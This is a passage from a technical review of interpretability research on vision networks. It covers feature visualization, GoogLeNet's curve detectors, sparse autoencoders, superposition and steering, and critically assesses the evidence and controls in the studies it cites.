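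These results cast doubt on interpolation. The space between two neurons matters mainly for images that activate both to some extent, and few of those will strongly activate either. If a picture at a neuron's maximum hardly helps people with a photograph at the 99th percentile, it is unlikely to help much with photographs in between. None of these experiments used a mixed direction, though, so this is an extrapolation from single neurons.

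### The case for optimisation

The main argument for optimised pictures is that they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what only correlates with its response. For example, they suggested that one neuron responded to dogs' fur and not to their eyes. *Feature Visualization* also checks its pictures against photographs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument directly. They took photographs that strongly activate a neuron in GoogLeNet and covered a square patch, either where this reduced the activation most or where it reduced the activation least. People who understand what causes the activation should be able to tell which of the two covered images activates the neuron more.

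Participants were right 67% of the time with optimised pictures as a guide and 60% of the time with no guide. They did just as well with ordinary photographs, or with a mixture of five photographs and four optimised pictures, as with optimised pictures alone. A simple rule that picked the image whose patch hid the less varied region scored 63% without using any information about the neuron. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

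A square patch is crude and may cover both the fur and the eyes. Optimised pictures could have a greater advantage with finer changes to the image. *Feature Accentuation* weakly supports this. Its participants saw photographs that activate a neuron for unusual reasons and had to predict which similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 58.4% of the time with altered photographs, 55.9% with the usual top-activating ones and 50.3% with neither. The paper reports a statistically significant improvement, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over ordinary photographs isn't convincing.

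The other half of the defence, checking pictures against photographs, is much stronger. Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. For instance, an interpolation can suggest that a network relates swirls to eyes, and photographs can then support or refute the idea.

### Visualizing learned directions

Recent work often applies feature visualization to directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. If these directions are more meaningful than neurons, their pictures may be easier to interpret. But the same optimiser makes the pictures, so changing the directions can't solve the problems above by itself.

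Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, used optimisation to visualise SAE directions in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Several directions gave recognisable pictures, such as roses, cables and human figures, while the single neurons shown in the paper gave mixtures, such as fur, paws and feathers. Optimisation also helped to interpret one direction whose top-activating images had no object in common. Its optimised pictures all showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the top-activating images turned out to share that diagonal composition.

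However, their method depends heavily on its starting point. Every run that started from random noise ended in noise, so they started from an image that Stable Diffusion generated while they pushed its activations along the direction they wanted to visualize. Some of the recognisable content could therefore have come from Stable Diffusion. This doesn't explain the diagonal strokes, because the images generated this way had no consistent diagonal structure.

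The optimised pictures also drove the diagonal direction to an activation of 10.6, far above its usual maximum of 3 to 4. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a similar gap for a single neuron, 14.3 against a usual 3 to 5, and took it as a sign that the optimiser had found an adversarial pattern. It is hard to see why the gap should count against the neuron but not the SAE direction. They also tuned the constraints separately for the two cases, so some of the difference in clarity may come from the settings. In one test, stronger constraints turned a muddy, crowd-like texture into something like cables. The direction's top-activating images also contained cables, which supports the second picture, but without those images it would have been hard to tell which picture better represented the direction.

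In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a network that classifies microscope images of human nerve cells, some with mutations that cause Parkinson's disease. They report that the optimised pictures match recognisable structures, such as mitochondria clustered around the nucleus, and present this as validation of the SAE's directions. Geirhos and colleagues advise against using optimised pictures as confirmation in this way. *ADAPT* (2026) extends the approach to text by searching for prompts that strongly activate SAE directions in a language model.

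In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust a picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximising an activation. They can do this for a class, a neuron or a direction that combines neurons. For the classes of a ResNet-50, a separate CLIP model recognised 66.6% of their pictures, compared with 6.7% for pictures made with the 2017 method and 69.1% for photographs.

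This largely deals with the problem of extreme activations, but it makes it less clear where the image's content comes from. When the target is a neuron inside the network, the reference images are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The resulting image will resemble those patches, and if they are misleading, it will be too. For a mixed direction between two neurons, the image would be a useful summary of the top photographs but not independent evidence that they share a meaning.

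### Controls that would make an interpolation informative

Nobody appears to have run a full set of controls on an interpolation between neurons, although none of them would be expensive. The closest published tests cover parts of what is needed:

| Control | Result that would favour meaningful directions | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise each frame separately, with no penalty or shared part | The content still changes gradually, even if the layout doesn't | Lucent's run for one pair of neurons, which reports only a total score |
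| Use random pairs of neurons, and pairs of random directions | Neurons give coherent middle frames more often than random directions do | Hand-picked random directions in *Feature Visualization*, without interpolation |
| Repeat the procedure in an untrained network | Coherent middle frames become rare | Apparently none |
| Record the activations for every frame | Middle frames activate both neurons at the same positions, and few unrelated ones | Bladon and Bent's figures for seven brain regions, without interpolation |
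| Rank photographs by their score along the mixed direction | The top photographs show the same hybrid as the optimised frame | Klindt and colleagues' equal-weight sums of neurons, without optimised frames |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because the optimiser, the constraints and the convolutional layers can all produce textures without learning. If the untrained network's sequences look as smooth and varied as the trained network's, those qualities can't be evidence of what the trained network learned to represent between two neurons.

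Ranking photographs is the most direct test, but one neuron alone can produce a high score, so researchers would have to report both activations as well as the total. They should also ask raters to match each middle frame to its top-ranked photographs, mixing in photographs for other pairs of neurons and not telling the raters which neurons are involved. If the raters do no better than chance, the smoothness of the sequence is irrelevant.

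## What lies between neurons that detect related things?

It is hard to tell whether an interpolation between a swirl and an eye has worked, because nobody knows what a picture halfway between them should look like. Interpolations between curves are easier to check. A curve that faces up and to the right is halfway between one that faces up and one that faces right, and a program can draw the halfway curve and show it to the network.

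GoogLeNet, which researchers also call InceptionV1, has a family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. A curve's orientation runs through the full 360 degrees, because an arch turned upside down becomes a cup. (A straight line looks the same after half a turn.)

### A family of curve detectors

In 2020, Nick Cammarata's group studied ten curve neurons in mixed3b, one of the network's early layers. They used several kinds of images because each kind leaves some doubts that can be resolved with another.

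Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs into four groups without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the neurons. The groups were curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and unrelated images. He had sampled the photographs evenly from weak to strong activations, to avoid looking only at the images that activated the neuron most. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But strong activations are rare, and curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the neuron's total activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. Some of the "unrelated" photographs did contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

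The researchers then rotated photographs and recorded all the neurons together. Each neuron's activation peaked around its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the next neuron's rose.

Drawn curves made it possible to vary orientation and curvature independently. The best of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour hardly mattered, and sharp angles had less effect than smooth curves. But barely visible changes in a drawing sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the activation bumps are less smooth up close than they look on average.

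The family covers nearly all orientations, but there are two large gaps and some smaller ones where no neuron has its peak response. Other neurons partly fill these gaps. They are called double curve detectors because they respond to curves at two very different orientations.

The group also worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by setting the weights of a new network by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as GoogLeNet's did, across a range of sizes and orientations. GoogLeNet's curve detectors are probably the best-understood group of neurons in a vision network, which makes the gaps between their preferred orientations more interesting. Either GoogLeNet is partly blind to curves at the orientations in between, or it represents them with combinations of neurons.

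### Curve features in the gaps

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that direction.

Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, such as those showing plain background, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Gorton trained the autoencoder until it had processed 5 billion activation vectors. GoogLeNet's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and for mixed3b Gorton used only the branch that contains most of the curve neurons. The autoencoder could learn eight times as many directions as this branch has neurons.

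Gorton then tested the learned features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata's group had used. Some features responded almost exactly like the known curve neurons. Others peaked at orientations between those neurons' peaks, where no single neuron did.

This is much better evidence than a row of similar-looking photographs, because the orientation of a drawn curve is objective. But Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. Gorton also doesn't compare the results with random directions. A random mixture of ten curve neurons would also have a peak somewhere, though probably a messier one.

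The features also help explain the double curve detectors. One of these neurons contributed mainly to three features. Two of them each responded to curves at one of the neuron's two orientations, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on having many features active at once. As the penalty increased, the third feature got weaker and the two single-curve features got stronger.

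Each missing curve feature could be a blend of the two neurons on either side of its gap, but the double curve detectors suggest that it could also come from subtracting one neuron from another. Suppose neuron D responds equally to curves at 80° and 200°, and neuron N responds only to curves at 200°. Then D − N responds to curves at 80° but not at 200°. The direction for 80° is a combination of neurons, but it doesn't lie between two neurons that prefer, say, 50° and 110°. Gorton's paper doesn't break the new curve features down into their neurons, so we can't tell how often either kind of combination occurs.

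Using only one branch may have left out some of the neurons that contribute to these features. When Gorton later trained autoencoders on the whole of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the curve neurons' branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so this limitation affects them less than most other features.

(Gorton also found that Lucent's copy of GoogLeNet differed from the original in a normalisation step, by enough to change its behaviour significantly, and corrected it. Scores from earlier Lucent runs may not carry over exactly to the original network.)

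### When an equal mix gives the curve in between

We can work out when a simple blend of two curve neurons would favour the curve between them. Take two invented neurons that prefer curves at 0° and 45°. Each has a maximum activation of 1 and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response with width w, so a curve d degrees from the preferred orientation gives

exp(−d²/2w²)

An equal mix of the two neurons favours whichever curve gives the highest sum:

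| Width w | Curve at 0° | Curve at 22.5° | Curve at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 15° | 1.01 | 0.65 | 1.01 |

With broad tuning, the intermediate curve activates both neurons at about 0.67, a higher total than activating one fully and the other at 0.20. With narrow tuning, it activates each at only 0.32, so a curve that fully activates one neuron scores higher. Each neuron prefers the same orientation in both cases, and only the overlap between their responses differs.

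The dividing line comes from the shape of the bell curve, which bends downwards within one width, w, of its centre and upwards beyond that. The midpoint between two neurons is half their separation from each centre, so the sum peaks there only if the separation is at most 2w. Neurons 45° apart therefore need a width of at least 22.5°. The change is gradual below this limit. At a width of 20°, the sum has two peaks, at about 6° and 39°, so the optimiser would still draw a curve turned slightly towards the middle.

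The curve turns unevenly during an interpolation even when the neurons are broadly tuned. With a tuning width of 25° and the usual six frames, the best orientations are about 0°, 2.5°, 9°, 36°, 42.5° and 45°. More than half of the turn happens between the third and fourth frames, and no frame shows the curve at the midpoint of 22.5°.

All this assumes the optimiser has to draw a single curve of a fixed size. A picture with curves at 0° and 45° side by side would total 1.20 for broad tuning, less than the intermediate curve, and 1.01 for narrow tuning, the same as the pure pictures.

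Cammarata's group found that curve neurons respond over a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter, because a tight curve contains more orientations. A full circle contains all of them. Optimising an image to activate two curve neurons might therefore produce a small circle, which activates both without being an intermediate case. A researcher can settle this by drawing curves of a fixed size, varying only their orientation, and recording which orientation activates the mixed direction most strongly.

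Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36° apart and each need a width of at least 18°. The real ones are unevenly spaced, and this requirement is hardest to meet for the neurons on either side of a large gap. So a simple blend of neighbours is least likely to work where Gorton found new features. This makes it more plausible that those features rely on other neurons, such as the double curve detectors.

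### One continuous feature or many separate ones?

If the network can represent a curve at 22.5°, it can presumably represent one at 22.6°. Treating every orientation as a separate feature would give infinitely many features. Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic describes an alternative, a multidimensional feature whose values form a curve or surface in activation space.

In Olah's account, each orientation has its own ray starting at zero. Distance along the ray is the feature's intensity, and changing the meaning requires moving at an angle to the ray. For example, if the curve feature occupies a plane and the angle in the plane equals the curve's orientation, a faint curve at 0° might be at (0.5, 0) and a strong one at (2, 0). An equally strong curve at 45° would be at about (1.41, 1.41).

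In such a plane, blending the activations for two curves works when their orientations are close but fails when they are opposite. The midpoint between the strong curves at 0° and 45° is about (1.71, 0.71), which is on the ray for 22.5° and only about 8% closer to zero than they are, so it represents a slightly fainter curve at the orientation in between. A curve at 180° would be at (−2, 0), and its midpoint with the curve at 0° is zero, which represents no curve.

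Each ray is still a direction in the ordinary sense, so a linear probe for curves at one orientation could work well. But no ray is more special than any other, so any finite list of curve features would be arbitrary.

Olah suggests checking for continuity to distinguish one multidimensional feature from a set of ordinary features that happen to be related. If a language model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a single continuous feature for time. If the model instead had seven separate features for the days of the week, there would be no reason to expect anything between them.

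The clearest demonstration comes from language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude might split into two independent numbers, but a circular feature doesn't, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values.

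They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activations with those for the other day. They also ran the continuity check and found that Mistral places "very early" on a given day closer to the day before, and "very late" closer to the day after.

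The circle alone would have been weaker evidence, because GPT-2 also has one but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether more exist.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gradually moved a language model's activations from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. A network's output changes continuously along almost any path through its activations, so, as with interpolated pictures, the smoothness matters less than whether the intermediate outputs make sense.

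### Would curves pass the same test?

Gorton's missing curve features don't settle whether GoogLeNet has one continuous curve feature. An SAE can cover a continuous feature with many directions, each responding to a small part of it, which is called tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that the SAEs kept improving slightly as they used more directions, up to dozens. Finding a new direction in a gap may therefore mean only that the SAE has divided the same circle into smaller parts.

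There is some counter-evidence. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if curves can be faint or strong, the SAEs stopped improving after about two directions per dimension. A flat circle would then get about four directions, too few to account for all the curve features Gorton found. In an SAE trained on mixed3b, many directions had a near-duplicate, but Michaud and colleagues note that these could be accidental copies rather than slices of a continuous feature.

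The curve feature may also need more than two dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE variant on GoogLeNet. The variant's basic unit is a block of several directions that switch on and off together. A single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, while ordinary SAE features and neurons each responded to a narrow range. The researchers conclude that each curve neuron captures part of one continuous feature.

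They had allowed the block 16 dimensions, so they could examine how it used them. As a curve turns through 360°, its activations trace a closed loop, and any closed loop is a sum of simpler motions called harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once per full turn, the second twice, and so on. A flat circle would have only the first. In the block, the first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation.

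To check that the higher harmonics weren't an artefact, Fel and colleagues gave the same block an artificial input made of a flat circle plus random noise. Each higher harmonic then accounted for only about 0.04%, so the original higher harmonics come from the network rather than from noise or the method.

This doesn't rule out a family of separate neurons with overlapping responses, though, because such a family produces higher harmonics too. Imagine a ring of neurons like the ones in the earlier example, evenly spaced around all orientations and with the same tuning width w. The share of the variation in harmonic k is then proportional to exp(−k²w²), with w in radians. A width of 20° gives the last column of this table:

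| Harmonic | GoogLeNet's curve response | The block | Invented ring of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

The ring comes close to the network's response, even though it contains only bump-shaped detectors. A continuous loop and a set of overlapping detectors can be two descriptions of the same geometry, so the harmonics can't show which is better.

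The match also gives a rough estimate of how broadly the real neurons are tuned. If their tuning width is about 20°, an equal mix of two neurons would favour the curve in between only if they are no more than 40° apart. Neighbours 36° apart would be just close enough.

The higher harmonics may help later layers distinguish similar curves. On a flat circle, the activations for curves 22.5° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a later layer would have trouble telling them apart. With the harmonics in GoogLeNet's curve response, the similarity is about 0.65, ignoring what all curves have in common. Olah had suggested in the note that networks might bend a feature into extra dimensions for this reason, and warned that what looks like noise beyond the first few dimensions may be essential.

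Fel and colleagues also made something close to an updated version of the 2017 interpolation, using DINOv3, a newer vision model that learns from images without labels. They found a block that responds to cabbages and cauliflowers, chose points along a path through its activations on real images, and optimised a picture for each point. The pictures changed gradually from leaves to florets, and photographs from the same parts of the block showed the same change. Because the path goes through activations that real images produce, the intermediate pictures are less likely to be artefacts of the optimisation. However, the examples were selected, and there are no comparable pictures for paths between unrelated features.

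Colour is another property that researchers can vary precisely. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text represent hue as a continuous loop, which is distorted, apparently by the separate words for colours. Hue would therefore make a good second test, but the results would reflect both the continuous variation in the images and the opposing effect of separate colour words.

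The evidence on curves lacks an intervention like the one Engels and colleagues carried out on days of the week. Fel and colleagues changed activations within blocks of an image generator and got varied pictures of pretzels and hats, but their evidence about curves comes only from observing activations. A comparable intervention in GoogLeNet would start with a drawing of a curve at 0° and replace the curve part of its activations with the values for 22.5°, leaving the rest unchanged. Neurons in the next layer that detect more complex shapes, such as spirals, should then respond as they do to a real drawing at 22.5°. As a control, researchers could insert the average of the activations for 0° and 45°. This average should affect the later neurons like a weaker curve at 22.5° if they respond to orientation continuously, or like two faint curves drawn on top of each other if they treat the two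 orientations as separate features.

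## Can more meaningful directions than the neurons be found?

Curves are an easy case because researchers know in advance which orientations to look for. For most of what a layer represents, they don't know what to look for, and single neurons can be a poor guide. Because of examples like the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, *Feature Visualization* suggested that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units". If they aren't, a different set of directions might separate the cats from the cars. Researchers have since built several methods that find candidate directions, but it has been harder to show that these directions are more meaningful than neurons.

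### Why one neuron might respond to cats and cars

A network can have polysemantic neurons even if it has enough neurons for all its features. If a two-neuron layer stores cats along one diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, and cars along the other, (1, −1)/√2, the first neuron responds to both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. Superposition is a harder problem, because when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, no rotation can do this.

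Elhage and colleagues explain how a network can still function this way. Take the earlier case of three features in a two-neuron layer, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the next layer has one neuron for each feature and uses the feature's direction as that neuron's weights. With each feature at strength 0 or 1, the three neurons get these values:

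| Features present | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the unwanted readings of −0.5, so the next layer can recover the feature exactly from two numbers. When two are present, their readings are half what they should be, and when all three are present, they still cancel out.

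Sparsity makes these failures rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of images, about 1% of the images with any of them have more than one. That figure rises to 57% if each feature appears in half of all images.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 to its neighbours' readings. ReLU doesn't remove positive interference, so this error remains unless the network subtracts a threshold first.

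Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But the toy networks only show that superposition can happen. Their designers chose the features, so the experiment doesn't show how to find unknown features in a real network.

### Splitting a neuron into concept vectors

One early approach was to take a polysemantic neuron and sort its top-activating images into groups. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this as follows:

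1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Represent each image by the activations of the whole layer, and group images whose vectors are close together.
3. Remove outliers, and drop any group with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining group, and scale the result to length one.

Each average is a concept vector. The experiments used 130 images from each ImageNet class and a late, 2,048-neuron layer of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. The top images for neuron 35 showed apples and sports, plus three net-like patterns that formed too small a group to keep. The method split the neuron into an apple direction and a sports direction, and the images that scored highest along each showed only that subject. Neuron 16, which responds to elliptical shapes, produced a single group. O'Mahony and colleagues found that most of the neurons they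 analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree.

Eight people then tested the concept vectors from the first eight neurons, a choice that avoided cherry-picking. They were shown images for one concept mixed with an intruder from another concept vector of the same neuron, and they identified the intruder every time. They also agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the clustering had already separated the two groups by their activations. Similar images tend to have similar activations, so clustering the images that score highest along a random direction would probably also produce coherent groups. The study did not test this.

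The number of concepts also depends on how close two images must be to share a group. For neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, a stricter threshold gave separate directions for scuba divers and for general scenes such as coral, while a looser one merged them. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts like these may vary continuously.

The method is also limited because it uses fewer than 0.1% of the images. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's activations into ranges and found the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. The best explanation changed with the range, so concept vectors based on the top 100 images can miss features that activate the neuron less strongly.

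### Clusters against neurons

Klindt and colleagues compared several search methods with neurons. They used the same score as in their test of neuron sums, the average similarity of the top five images, which they call the interpretability index. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images' activations in a separate vision network.

Klindt and colleagues first checked whether LPIPS could stand in for people. In experiments by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, participants had chosen which of two photographs strongly activated a neuron. For the same pairs, LPIPS chose the photograph it rated more similar to the neuron's top images. Its agreement with the participants reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only in the early layers of a ResNet-50. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited their main comparison to an early layer.

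The methods included principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder. K-means worked best. This simple algorithm divides images into a fixed number of groups with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Its average index was −0.0159 in arbitrary units, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, and both scored higher than the neurons. The k-means result was nearly the same with 128, 256 or 512 groups.

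This was early evidence that there are more meaningful directions than the neurons, but the comparison was biased towards clustering. K-means groups images by their activations in one convolutional network, and LPIPS measures their similarity using activations in another. Images that are close in one network are likely to be close in the other, whether or not the group's centre is a meaningful direction in the first network's activation space.

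An untrained network showed the same gap between clusters and neurons, so the gap can't be evidence of what the network learned. But training changed the best predictor of which images activated a direction from colour to the class label. Clusters also beat single units in brain scans, where each unit is a small cube of tissue containing many neurons. The scanner's grid sets the boundaries of these cubes, so this result provides little evidence about how the brain organises its features.

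Klindt and colleagues also interpolated using real images. They moved in a straight line between the centres of distant clusters and measured at each step how similar the nearest images were. Similarity dropped sharply between the centres, so the space between unrelated concepts in this layer doesn't seem to hold a coherent blend. Some drop was likely anyway, because k-means places its centres where similar images gather.

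### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE doesn't have to assign each image to one group. It can mix several directions, which is a better match for the idea of superposition. Its encoder computes the strength f of each direction from the activation vector x, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild x:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, b and b_enc are constant vectors, and σ is usually ReLU. In the standard version, training minimises

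‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Another version, TopK, keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE can undo the superposition in the triangle example. If its encoder and decoder both use d₁, d₂ and d₃, the input (1, 0) gives strengths of 1, 0 and 0 after ReLU, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly.

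The same example shows how training can give an SAE a feature that the network doesn't have. When the first two features occur together, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which also has length one. An SAE with a spare direction can learn this sum and, with suitable thresholds, represent the pair with one strength of 1. Representing the features separately takes two strengths of 1, which doubles the penalty. If cats and cars often appeared together, the SAE could therefore learn a "cat and car" direction even though the network stored them separately.

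*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) lists this merging as a known failure. An SAE can also split one concept over several directions, or learn a general direction that stops responding to cases covered by a more specific one. So low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE has found the network's own features.

### Scores that disagree

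Researchers can't check most SAE directions against drawings the way Gorton checked curves, so they rely on general interpretability scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these scores agree and adds one adapted from work on language models.

To compute the score, the researchers divide images into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model write a caption for each square. They give a language model the captions and the activation in each square for five images that strongly activate an SAE direction, and have it propose what the direction responds to. The language model then uses this proposal to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

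They trained three types of SAE on three image networks and three datasets. Matching pursuit, the third type, chooses its directions one after another. Averaging their results over the nine combinations of network and dataset gives:

| SAE type | Share of directions active | Variation reproduced | Prediction score | Similarity of activating images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 96% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
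| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three types reproduce the activations almost equally well, but the two measures of interpretability rank them differently. Matching pursuit has the best prediction score but the worst monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a direction are. Across all 27 combinations, the two scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the standard measures, such as reconstruction quality and sparsity.

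A few standard measures did correlate with one another, but not always as expected. SAEs with fewer active directions tended to have more similar directions, whereas according to the usual theory, sparse activity should go with nearly perpendicular directions.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the prediction score by giving people the same task. People's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87) across 14 images for just two SAE directions, "branches" and "water". This suggests that the language model and the participants tended to do well on the same images, but it doesn't show that people would rank hundreds of directions, or three types of SAE, in the same order as the score.

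The low scores may also reflect these particular SAEs more than SAEs in general. In the standard type, half of the directions were active at once, which is not very sparse. Captions also omit visual detail, so a direction that consistently responds to a subtle texture could still score badly. In one setting, shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, which confirms that the procedure uses their content. But the comparison didn't include untrained SAEs or the networks' own neurons, so it can't show whether the learned directions are an improvement over either.

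Klotz and colleagues did include untrained SAEs. They used photographs that people had labelled with attributes, such as a bird's belly pattern, and tested how well an SAE direction's activity matched each label. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly and a direction is active for 80 photographs, 60 of them with stripes. Then 75% of the photographs that activate the direction show stripes, and the direction is active for 60% of the striped bellies. The F1 score combines these two figures, here giving about 0.67. Because an SAE may split a concept across several directions, the method can also match a label to a small group of directions and count the group as active when any member is.

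Large SAEs have more directions to choose from, so some will match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for this.

They also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. When a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the directions matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. This is a harder test, because a direction that responds to the habitat where striped birds live could match the labels well but shouldn't react when only the belly changes.

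Of the scores they compared, only the match with labels and the response to these changes reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, while the monosemanticity score hardly distinguished them. Like Klindt and colleagues' index, the monosemanticity score measures how similar a direction's activating images are, so this result further weakens the earlier comparison. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but often responded less accurately to single changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance.

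These tests are good evidence that training an SAE produces directions closer to human concepts than chance would. They can't assess a direction for something nobody has labelled.

### Changing one direction at a time

The image pairs test what activates a direction. Steering changes the activations along the direction to test how it affects later computation. Unlike top-activating images, steering can separate properties that always appear together in photographs.

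In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used models that pass the output of an image network to a language model. They gave the image network a blank white picture, added one SAE direction to its activations, and prompted the language model to describe the picture. To check a description, they generated images from it and measured whether those images activated the SAE feature more than random photographs did.

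For 1,000 features in the image network of Google's Gemma 3, the results were:

| Source of the description | Chance that a drawing beats a random photograph | Average activation on the drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added to a blank picture | 69% | 0.353 |
| Top-activating photographs | 74% | 0.365 |
| Direction added to those photographs | 81% | 0.518 |
| Random direction of equal length, blank picture | 44% | 0.008 |
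| Another feature's direction, blank picture | 45% | 0.008 |

The controls matter because a language model may describe something regardless of how it is steered. Without steering, the largest Gemma model described the blank picture as a bird in flight. Descriptions from random or swapped directions failed to activate the feature, so the successful descriptions must contain information about that particular direction.

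Steering alone did slightly worse than top-activating photographs, but it avoided one of their typical errors. For one feature, the photographs led to a description of a bird on a branch with blossoms, while steering led to one of thin, tangled branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features where the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active parts of images. Between 19 and 125 of these features got an animal description from the photographs and a background description from steering, depending on how the photographs were presented.

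The random control tests whether a random direction leads to a description of the SAE feature, but there is no reason to expect that it would. A fairer control would have the language model describe the random direction and then test whether the drawings activate that same direction. If they did so as often as for SAE directions, the test would give no evidence that SAE directions are more meaningful than random ones.

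Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the changed activations back into a picture. An SAE gives feature k a strength f_k and a direction d_k at each position in the image. They replace the activation vector h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)f_k d_k

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. Because the formula adds only the difference to the original activations, the SAE's reconstruction errors don't affect the result. A separate decoder then turns the edited activations into an image.

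The photographs that activated one feature most all showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have been responding to the colour, the pose or birds in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that it responded to colour.

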